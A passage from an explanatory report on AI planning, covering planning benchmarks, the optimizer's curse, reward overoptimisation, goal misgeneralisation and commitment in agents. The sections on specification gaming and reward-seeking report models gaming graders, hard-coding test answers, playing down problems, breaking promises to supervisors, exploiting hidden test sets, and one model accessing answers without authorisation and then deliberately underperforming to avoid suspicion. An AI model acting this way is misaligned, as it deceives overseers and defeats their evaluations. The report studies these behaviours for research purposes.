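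A model may also write a valid plan without having searched for it. In the block problems, Gemini often unstacked everything onto the table and then built the required towers. This method always works and doesn't require comparing alternatives, much like the programmed policies that Chen and colleagues tested. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models did especially well in domains with repetitive action patterns.

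Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, offer evidence that planning ability has two parts. They gave 1,040 questions of eight types to open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. Some questions asked which actions were possible or what an action would change. Others asked which facts could ever become true, or which facts every successful plan must make true along the way (its "landmarks"). The researchers then fitted a statistical model from educational testing:

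P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Each θ is a model's level on one ability, each *b* is the question's difficulty on that ability, and σ turns the difference into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on one part and 10% on the other has a 9% chance of answering correctly.

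This formula fitted the answers better than a formula with only one ability. Huang and colleagues call the two abilities operational reasoning (working out what one action does) and structural enumeration (keeping track of everything that could be reached). Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but left structural enumeration almost unchanged.

Huang and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5-27B what seemed to be missing, a complete list of reachable states, and its accuracy on questions about reachability rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because its programs described the problem wrongly or listed the states incorrectly. The complete list didn't help with questions about landmarks, which supposedly need the same ability. Accuracy on those went from 53.8% to 52.3%. The distinction between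 predicting outcomes and searching among strategies is plausible and fits the difference between following a known method and searching. Nobody has yet shown that it applies to the strongest models, which Huang and colleagues didn't test.

Results on newer models are good but uneven. *BANGLAPLAN* (2026) tested planning under constraints in Bangla on models including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Models that reasoned before answering got 80.3% to 98.7% of the answers exactly right, while models that answered directly got at most 30.9%. Turning on reasoning in one 27-billion-parameter model raised its score by 49.4 points. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), Claude 4.6's success rate ranged from 56.1% to 97.9% across three kinds of problem, and GPT-5.2's ranged from 6.2% to 64.2%.

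The models do much worse when they have to plan from pictures. Ge and colleagues had models choose one action at a time in five visual puzzles, such as rotating pipes until they connect or surrounding a moving cat with blocks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49.8% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.8%, while people scored at least 83% on every task in an earlier version of the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had kept up with the best classical planners on written problems, succeeded in 4.2%. Some of these failures probably came from misreading the picture, in which case even a perfect search would have started from the wrong state.

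## Why the highest-scoring strategy can be the wrong one

A better search finds strategies with higher scores, which helps only if the scores are right. Suppose the hospital robot's planner compares several hundred routes, takes the one with the highest score, and the trip goes badly. The score may have been noisy, so that the route looked good by luck. The objective may have left something out, as it did when the robot chose the emergency passage in the three-route calculation. Or training may have given the robot a different goal from the one its designers assigned. Scoring the trip again afterwards, under the assigned objective, helps to tell these faults apart:

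| Fault | Score after the trip | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy score | Lower than predicted | The route was quick in a few lucky simulations but is usually slow |
| Incomplete objective | As high as predicted | The medicine arrives quickly, through a passage the hospital wanted to keep clear |
| Different learned goal | Low, although the robot moved competently | The robot expertly reaches ward 4, where it always went in training, with medicine for ward 7 |

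Each fault needs a different fix. Running more simulations reduces noise, but it would only reduce the planner's uncertainty about the emergency passage. Rewriting the objective doesn't help if the robot's policy is frozen and has already learned to pursue something else.

### Noisy scores and the optimizer's curse

Suppose every strategy is truly worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate is right on average. The highest of several estimates is not, because a strategy reaches the top of the list by having a large error in its favour. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, gave this effect its name. The expected score of the apparent winner depends on how many strategies the planner compares:

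| Strategies compared | Expected score of the best-looking one | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0 |

When the number of strategies, n, is large, the expected top score grows roughly like √(2 ln n). This growth is slow but never stops, so the more strategies a planner compares, the further the result falls short of what its owner expected.

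The problem shrinks when the strategies differ in value. With two strategies of equal value, the winner's score is on average 0.56 too high. If one is truly 3 points better than the other, the average excess is only 0.06, because the better one nearly always wins, even without a lucky score. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation results changed the sizes of the disappointments they had reported but not this pattern.

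If every estimate is equally noisy, the highest-scoring strategy is still the best guess, and the only mistake is to expect it to do as well as its score. The planner can choose the wrong strategy when some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose the robot has used the lift route hundreds of times and scores it at 83, with an error of about 2 points either way. It has simulated a basement route three times and scores it at 90, with an error of about 15. The planner picks the basement route, mostly because a noisier score is more likely to be far too high.

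Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected before making it. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions, the correction is

corrected score = m + [ V / (V + E) ] × (score − m)

Here *m* is the average true value of strategies of this kind, V is the variance of their true values, and E is the variance of the error in this score. Suppose routes in the hospital are worth 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so V = 100.

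- Lift: 70 + 100/(100 + 4) × 13 = 82.5
- Basement: 70 + 100/(100 + 225) × 20 = 76.2

The lift now scores highest. In the earlier case, where every strategy is worth 0, V is also 0, so the formula correctly scores them all 0.

A planner rarely knows *m* and V in advance, but it can estimate them from the scores themselves. If the errors have a variance of 1 and the scores of a hundred strategies also have a variance of about 1, errors account for almost all the variation in the scores, and the planner should shrink them nearly all the way to their average. Statisticians call this hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used it, as did a similar paper published a year after theirs.

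Shrinking can fail if the prior is wrong. If the hospital opens a new footbridge that really is worth 95, the planner will mark it down as if its high score were a fluke. Shrinking can also fail when estimates share an error. If the map doesn't show a locked door, every route through that door is overrated by the same amount, and comparing those routes with one another won't reveal the mistake.

The worst case is a rare but very large error. Suppose one route in a thousand triggers a bug in the simulator that adds 500 points. A planner that scores ten routes has about a 1% chance of triggering the bug, while one that scores ten thousand is almost certain to. The correction used for the basement would shrink the score of an ordinary route that the bug raises to 570, but only to about 224, still far above any route the bug didn't affect. The formula assumes that extreme errors are as rare as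 they would be in a normal distribution, and a wide search is very likely to find errors that break this assumption.

### Objectives that leave something out

**Specification gaming** means satisfying an objective as written without achieving what its designer wanted. **Reward hacking** means almost the same thing, but researchers tend to use that term for systems that learn from reward.

In a classic example from 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent that had learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The designers wanted it to finish the race, but they trained it on the game's score, which it could raise by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about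 20% higher than human players on average.

The score accurately counted the points the agent earned, and more practice would have made the agent better at circling. A designer could subtract points for going the wrong way, as the hospital did for the emergency passage, but this fixes only an omission that somebody has already noticed.

Such omissions are hard to rule out completely. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues called a proxy objective "unhackable" if raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises their result as showing that any nontrivial pair of objectives that meets this standard must rank all policies the same way. A proxy that is merely close to the true objective therefore doesn't meet the standard.

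Coding agents provide many recent examples, because the tests they are meant to pass are often in files they can find. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely write the expected test answers directly into a program, train on test data, and play down problems in their work. In the earlier Django example, a model made a broken flush command pass its test without repairing the command.

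In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested two checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3. In 39% to 42% of test attempts, the checkpoint's final action was aimed at the grader, the automatic process that scores its output. In 30% to 32%, its written reasoning discussed the grader. On some tests, the checkpoints searched for or read the grading script in up to a third of attempts. The researchers designed these tests to bring out the behaviour, and the checkpoints had received no safety training, so these rates don't measure how often a released coding agent cheats on ordinary work.

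Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of a finished model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test set. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

Models can find loopholes without being told to look for them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games, each with a loophole, such as a flawed measure of success or a chance for the model to grade itself. Models trained on these games with reinforcement learning often learned to use the loopholes.

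### What happens as optimisation increases

A flawed objective can still be useful for a while. As a beginner learns to steer in CoastRunners, both the score and the chance of finishing the race go up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the point at which a higher score stops improving the intended result for language models.

The researchers studied reward models, which learn from comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which answer people will prefer. Measuring human preferences at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled the comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and used the gold model to score them.

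They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score serves as the reward and changes the language model's weights. To measure how far each method had moved from the original model, they used the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they come apart. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed these curves:

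- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The first term is the benefit of optimising and the second is the damage, which grows faster. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. To see the shape of the best-of-n curve, take α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
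| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The result is best at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the program has lost everything it gained, while the proxy score has kept rising. With reinforcement learning, the result peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then declines more gradually.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same distance.

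Gao and colleagues derived what should happen if the proxy were the true score plus independent noise, either normally distributed or within narrow limits. Their result is essentially the shrinkage formula, under which an answer with a higher proxy score is always better on average, but by less than the proxy suggests. Noise of that kind would never make harder optimisation counterproductive. Since the true score did fall, the proxies must have had either much more extreme errors or blind spots that let the optimised answers score too highly.

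Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In this experiment, the penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't give a better true score at any given distance from the original model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. A later section covers other limits, including short-sighted training and quantilizers, which choose at random among good strategies instead of taking the top one.

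The experiment used models from the GPT-3 generation and a gold standard that was itself a neural network, but the general shape of its results has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, the reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods too, so removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. A simple quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the exact formula isn't settled.

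Aouad and colleagues asked how the amount of preference data limits the gain. In their mathematical model, answers have normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. A system that has learned from M comparisons and may move a KL divergence of K from the original can gain at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where *p* is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With σ = 1 and 2pM = 100, the data support a gain of at most 3.0, and moving further than K = 4.6 can't raise that limit. A hundred times as much data raises the limit only to 4.3. The formula has the same √(2 ln n) form as the optimizer's curse because both come from picking the largest of many random draws. With perfect information, that growth is real improvement; with none, it is all disappointment.

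The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable score. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too close to tell which form is right, while growth in proportion to M explained only 57.1%. Under either logarithmic form, collecting more comparisons moves the peak very slowly, and a developer who optimises ten times harder without better data is unlikely to gain much.

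### When training teaches a different goal

In the boat race, the agent did well by the objective it was given. An agent can also learn to pursue the wrong goal when the reward is exactly what its designers want. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and called it **goal misgeneralisation**. In a new environment, the agent keeps its skills but acts as though it had a different objective, and it earns little reward.

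One experiment puts a mouse in a maze with keys and chests. Each chest takes one key to open, and the mouse earns a reward only for opening chests. In training there are twice as many chests as keys. Keys are therefore scarce, and a mouse that collects every key it can find will also open nearly as many chests as possible. The researchers then tested the mouse in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

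With discounting, the detour lowers the mouse's return. Suppose there are ten keys and three chests, each chest is worth 1 point, and γ = 0.99. A mouse that opens the chests on steps 10, 20 and 30 has a discounted return of about 2.5. If it collects all the keys first and opens the chests on steps 60, 70 and 80, its return is about 1.5. The training reward would have penalised this behaviour, but situations where it would do so were rare in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the same point about its own version of the game. Most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests barely distinguish a mouse that values chests from one that also values keys, while most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests do distinguish them.

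Collecting keys is an instrumental subgoal here, useful only for reaching something else, but training made it a goal in its own right. The language model GPT-OSS-20B appeared to make the same mistake in the maze experiment described earlier, when it took wrong steps towards a useless key.

A second experiment suggests that varying the goal's location during training can help. In CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs through a level to reach a coin, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end during training. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran straight past it to the end of the level. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made this much less common. The levels had already varied a great deal in layout, but that hadn't helped because the coin was still always at the end.

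These agents were networks that choose each move from the current screen, and nobody showed that they plan. Saying that an agent's goal is keys describes its behaviour, so the problems Rajcic and Søgaard raised with such descriptions apply here. Langosco and colleagues admit that other goals could fit, and for CoinRun they needed extra tests to favour "move right" over "move to the wall". But planners can also pursue the wrong goal. In CoinRun, the part of the network that estimated value learned a different proxy from the part that chose moves. A planner that used such an estimate to score unfinished strategies would search competently for the wrong thing, even if its designers had written the objective perfectly.

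### Learning to please the grader

Every task in reinforcement learning comes with a grader, so "do whatever the grader rewards" is a goal that fits all of them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the o3 study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model **reward-seeking** when it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a user asks a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even numbers, and the checkpoint answers 4.

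Catching this is usually harder, because a reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Asking the model doesn't help much either, since it may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues' solution is to change what the model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour follows:

1. They write thousands of articles, memos and textbook passages about a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. The styles are harmless alternatives, such as single or double quotation marks.
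2. They train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies ordinary programming tasks and count how often each uses the first style.

The grader gap is the difference between the two rates. If the first copy uses single quotes in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. The swap matters because a model told only that the grader likes single quotes may infer that users like them too. In early trials without an opposing preference, the method couldn't identify whether a model had been built to please the grader or the users.

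To check the final version, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please every time. On the other three sets of tasks, it failed for the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame that model's weak training, which is plausible but also convenient. A better check came from two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. That training raised the average grader gap for one coding style from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more thoroughly.

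They then examined four checkpoints from the o3 run. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the other parties grew during training, while the gaps among those other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short programming tasks and on one set of agent tasks, but mixed on two others, including the set of real programming exercises that most resembles an agent's everyday work.

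Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it then turns out that the job can't be finished without that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
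| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's, and the late checkpoint followed the grader's preference each time. It therefore looked very honest in one condition and very dishonest in the other. An evaluator who ran only one version of the test would have drawn a confident but unreliable conclusion about the model's character. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern.

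This finding about o3 may or may not hold for reinforcement learning in general. The study covers one training run, without safety training, and mostly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues mention related findings from Anthropic, including a monitor that detected signs of grader awareness inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt never mentioned grading. But a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The effect did not appear. Olmo may be different, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs strongly enough. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their own procedure repeatedly before it worked, and they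 warn that a null result on a new model could mean either.

### Why varied training may make this worse

Varied training levels helped the agent in CoinRun, but the theory so far suggests that varied tasks would encourage reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for working out which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

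In a simplified example, suppose a developer can run 10,000 training attempts. With 10 different tasks, the model gets 1,000 attempts at each, enough to learn a separate good habit for every task. With 1,000 tasks, it gets only 10 attempts at each, so the separate habits stay weak. A general strategy such as "work out what the grader checks, then do that" can improve through all 10,000 attempts in both cases. *Physics of RL*, which used an earlier toy model, found that enough task variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

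In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly penalises "run to the right" because running right no longer reliably earns the reward. But adding tasks can't penalise "do what the grader rewards", because the grader determines the reward on every task.

The argument has a gap, because "do what the user meant" also works across many tasks, so variety should favour it too. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader rewards something other than what the user meant, or where reward-seeking is easier for the model to learn. Better graders would therefore reduce the pressure towards reward-seeking even if the tasks were just as varied. Van der Weij and colleagues report tests of their framework on several training set-ups, but predicting selection pressure is not enough to forecast which goals a particular commercial model will have.

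### Models that understand what was meant

Many people consider the boat example outdated. They argue that the boat agent had only a score to guide it, while a language model can also draw on what it has learned about races. A model told to win would not circle a lagoon, and one told to get medicine to ward 4 would probably work out that a hospital wants its emergency passage clear. On this view, agents took objectives literally because they couldn't understand instructions, and the problem will fade as they improve.

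The reply is right that a model that can infer unstated wishes will leave fewer accidental gaps between the instruction and the result, and that its designers don't have to think of every penalty in advance. But the reply also assumes that the model will act on what it infers. The checkpoint that answered 4 had not misunderstood the word "odd". In one transcript from the promise experiment, the model's reasoning included "This is explicit deception" shortly before it used the forbidden tool. Højmark and colleagues picked these transcripts for their clarity, so they don't show how common such reasoning is, but the 87% and 9% figures don't depend on them.

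A case from Anthropic is even harder to explain as literal-mindedness. According to Højmark and colleagues' account of the company's report on Claude Mythos, the model got unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model has to understand very well what its examiners want to reason like that. Some of the 2026 security incidents, described in a later section, also raise the question of why an agent carried on past a limit it had evidence for.

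So understanding is necessary but not sufficient, because the model's behaviour also depends on which goal training has strengthened. Training can also strengthen the goals developers intend. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports mixing a small amount of training in beneficial traits into a much broader reinforcement-learning run. The resulting model was more truthful, more open to correction and harder to steer towards harm. It also did better on dozens of evaluations, including ones for reward hacking and deception that were unlike anything in the added training. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to push models towards cheating. However, a model that had only become better at guessing what evaluators reward would also have improved on many of those tests. Measuring the grader gap before and after the added training would help distinguish the two explanations.

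## Carrying out, revising and abandoning a plan

When the hospital planner found a trolley blocking its route, it dropped that route and computed a new one. It could instead have recomputed the route after every move, or kept following the old one despite the trolley. The best choice depends on how long planning takes and how fast the surroundings change.

### Why commit to a plan

Commitment is useful to people and robots because they lack the computing power to compare every strategy again at every moment. The philosopher Bratman (1987) developed a theory in which intentions about the future are parts of partial plans, which shape a person's later reasoning.

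*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this theory into a design for artificial agents. The longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its starting assumptions. A plan reduces how much the agent has to deliberate. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting can concentrate on how to get there and ignore options that would make them late. A plan can also leave details open. For example, a person can decide to buy a book today and choose between two credit cards at the till.

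In their design, a quick compatibility filter discards options that conflict with the current plan. Suppose the robot is carrying medicine to ward 4 when someone asks it to fetch a blood sample from the basement. Going now would delay the medicine, so the filter discards the request without working out its value. A second mechanism, the filter override, lists conditions under which a conflicting option gets full deliberation, such as when a request is marked as an emergency.

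The override can go wrong in two ways. It may trigger deliberation that leaves the plan unchanged, which wastes time. Or it may fail to trigger deliberation that would have changed the plan, so the robot misses something important. Making the override more sensitive reduces missed opportunities but wastes more time.

Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, points out that the override has to take less computation than deliberation, since otherwise the agent could deliberate every time. The override therefore can't predict the result of deliberation perfectly. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider whenever a conflicting option is valuable enough on a single dimension, provided the agent can check that dimension with almost no computation. The emergency label works this way. This rule may miss an option that is moderately good in several ways. The blood sample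 might be fairly urgent, fairly close and able to save a second trip, but still not reach the threshold on any single measure.

### The belief-desire-intention loop

Programmers know this family of designs as belief-desire-intention, or BDI. The names refer to stored data. Beliefs are the agent's current information, desires are results it could pursue, and intentions are the ones it has committed to, along with its plans for achieving them. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, connected the theory of such agents with working systems. The standard loop runs as follows for the hospital robot:

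1. **Generate options.** A request for medicine in ward 4 arrives, and the program lists the northern and southern routes.
2. **Deliberate.** It selects the northern route.
3. **Update intentions.** It adds this route to its commitments.
4. **Execute.** It makes the next move.
5. **Read new events.** A sensor reports a trolley ahead.
6. **Drop what has succeeded.** Nothing has yet.
7. **Drop what has become impossible.** The northern route goes, but the delivery stays, so the next pass selects the southern route.

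Many BDI programs take their plans from a library that people wrote in advance. A program that runs the first plan matching an event, without comparing predicted results, is close to a reactive agent, even if it is described as having beliefs and desires.

Steps 6 and 7 determine how persistent the agent is. In 1991 the same two researchers had distinguished three kinds of commitment. A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it has achieved it. A *single-minded* agent also drops an intention that has become impossible. An *open-minded* agent also drops one that no longer serves a current goal. If ward 4 closes during the trip, only the blindly committed robot keeps trying to get in. If the ward is open but the patient has gone home, the single-minded robot still makes the delivery, while the open-minded one stops once it learns that nobody there needs the medicine.

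### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied how often an agent should reconsider its plan. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear. The agent scored points by reaching holes before they vanished, and its effectiveness was the share of available points it scored. A "bold" agent reconsidered only after finishing its current plan, while a "cautious" agent reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed.

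Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent their time rethinking plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because they stopped heading for holes that had disappeared.

A small calculation shows why thinking time matters too. Suppose there is one hole at a time. It starts ten moves from the agent and has a fixed chance of vanishing during each tick, the time one move takes. When it vanishes, another appears ten moves from the agent. A bold agent thinks once, walks to the hole and finds out only on arrival whether it is still there, while a cautious agent thinks before every move.

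| Agent | Holes filled per 1,000 ticks, 0.1% chance of vanishing | Holes filled per 1,000 ticks, 10% chance of vanishing |
|---|---|---|
| Bold, thinking takes 0.1 ticks | 98 | 34 |
| Cautious, thinking takes 0.1 ticks | 90 | 45 |
| Bold, thinking takes 1 tick | 90 | 29 |
| Cautious, thinking takes 1 tick | 49 | 13 |
| Thinks for 1 tick, then checks for free that the hole is still there | 90 | 46 |

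When thinking is quick, the winning agent depends on how fast the world changes. When thinking is slow, the bold agent wins at both speeds. The agent in the last row matches the bold one in the slow world and does much better in the fast one. It does so by replacing most of its thinking with a quick check for one specific event, which is essentially what a good filter override does.

The calculation may help explain a later result. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to manage fuel, stockpile tiles and match tile shapes to holes. Pollack compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 speeds of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 ticks for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher than the least committed at every speed, although the difference wasn't statistically significant at the slowest and the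 fastest. Its advantage grew as the world sped up, then shrank.

Pollack's explanation is that a faster world offers more options to waste time on but also makes each missed opportunity matter more. The richer Tileworld gave agents more to deliberate about, so reconsidering probably took longer than in the simplified one. Slower reconsideration would favour commitment, as it does in the lower half of the table.

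### Reacting or planning first in language-model agents

A language model running the ReAct loop chooses one action at a time, so it can respond to every result but may lose track of the overall task. Writing a plan first should help if the agent follows it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on this (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B), using household tasks from ALFWorld, website tasks from Mind2Web and WebArena, and programming repairs from SWE-bench Verified.

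In one set-up, the model used ReAct without a written plan. In another, it wrote a plan and then ran the same loop with the plan in its prompt. In the last, ordinary software controlled the run and made it follow one of four planning modes:

- **Predefined:** write the whole plan and follow it without changes.
- **Sequential:** carry out one step, look at the result and revise the rest.
- **Hierarchical:** split the task into subgoals and give each to a separate worker.
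- **Search:** write several plans, carry out each one and keep the attempt that a judge prefers.

When the plan was only in the prompt, agents often abandoned its structure. A checking program counted the structure as kept if the agent carried out every checkable step in the stated order, even with extra actions in between. Oota and colleagues report that agents kept the structure in 22% to 45% of runs on three of the benchmarks, though their detailed results include 12% for Gemma on SWE-bench. On WebArena, the range was 42% to 68%. Agents kept the structure of longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept it for 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven.

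These percentages are rough. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed only modestly (0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the checking program's judgments matched theirs about as well. Leaving a plan can also be the right thing to do, as when an agent skips "open the drawer" because the drawer is already open.

Success rates are therefore more informative. These are DeepSeek's:

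| Set-up | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no written plan | 44.0% | 38.4% |
| Plan in the prompt | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Predefined, enforced | 55.6% | 37.2% |
| Sequential, enforced | 63.3% | 39.5% |
| Hierarchical, enforced | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| Search, enforced | 91.8% | 40.0% |
| Mode chosen by the model, enforced | 72.1% | 41.5% |

Matching the executor to the plan raised success on ALFWorld from 48% to 92%, but the 92% comes from using search on every task, and search gets several attempts at each one. When ReAct was given three attempts and the same judge, search still led by 12 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. The hierarchical executor's 84% success rate is also good evidence for enforcing the plan, since it didn't depend on choosing among complete attempts. The gain on SWE-bench was much smaller. Hierarchical planning scored 8 percentage points higher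 than putting the plan in the prompt, but only 6 points higher than having no written plan.

The predefined mode resembles a bold agent, and the sequential mode resembles a cautious one. The sequential mode did better in seven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark and the predefined mode in the other five, so neither is a safe default.

The models were bad at choosing a mode for themselves. In eleven of the twelve combinations, using the best single mode for every task beat following the model's choices. Success hardly changed when the researchers shuffled each model's choices at random among the tasks, so the models had general preferences but showed no reliable sign of fitting the mode to the task. Worked examples helped in some cases, raising DeepSeek's success on ALFWorld from 66% to 81% when it reasoned before choosing.

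Choosing better among the modes might not improve results much. Picking the best of the four modes for each task in hindsight beats using any single mode, but it amounts to four attempts at every task. Giving the best single mode three retries removed almost all of the difference on the three benchmarks where this comparison is reported. A developer would probably do better to test the four modes and use the best one throughout than to ask the model to choose each time.

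A judge's rating of a written plan was also a poor predictor of whether it would succeed. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's sequential plans got the highest average quality score, 2.84 out of 3, and succeeded 64% of the time. Its search plans scored 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time.

### Planning well and acting badly

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, agents did much worse when they acted one step at a time than when they wrote out a whole plan without acting. GPT-4o solved at most 40% of the solvable tasks step by step, but 77.5% when it wrote out a whole plan, the best result of any model. An agent that can watch the results of its actions ought to do at least as well as one that plans without acting. The paper proves this for its own test environment, where an agent can look up the task, write a complete plan internally and then carry it out step by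 step.

The acting agents could inspect the current state at any time, and their instructions advised them to do so when unsure, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions. About two-thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks ended because they tried an impossible action, such as picking up an object with a full gripper. The experimenters compare them with Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents. The comparison is not exact, because bold agents finish a plan before they start acting.

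Adding a critic didn't help. This second call to the same model reviewed each proposed action, but it saw only the same history and couldn't inspect the state either. Impossible actions ended nearly as many attempts as before. The share of attempts that ran out of permitted steps rose from 0.6% to 15%, because every rejected proposal used up a step. The experimenters recommend a validator that blocks invalid actions, so that checking doesn't depend on the model choosing to do it.

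The agents were also poor at giving up, recognising impossible tasks in under 10% of attempts, whether they planned or acted. They wrongly called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts, so they were hardly ever considering the possibility, rather than considering it and misjudging. They almost never carried out step 7 of the BDI loop, which is to drop what has become impossible. A later section describes agents at OpenAI that were given impossible tasks, and shows how this failure can cause harm.

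This test used older models, including the small GPT-4o mini, and it was harsh because a single invalid action ended the attempt. A real program often returns an error message and lets the agent try again. Newer models are much better at writing whole plans, as Corrêa and colleagues found. The gap between planning and acting may also have narrowed, but confirming that would require testing how well newer models act.

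### Reliability over long tasks

Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. The *pⁿ* formula for prediction errors also gives an agent's chance of completing *n* steps, if any error ruins the task. With reliability *p* per step, that chance falls to one half after

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

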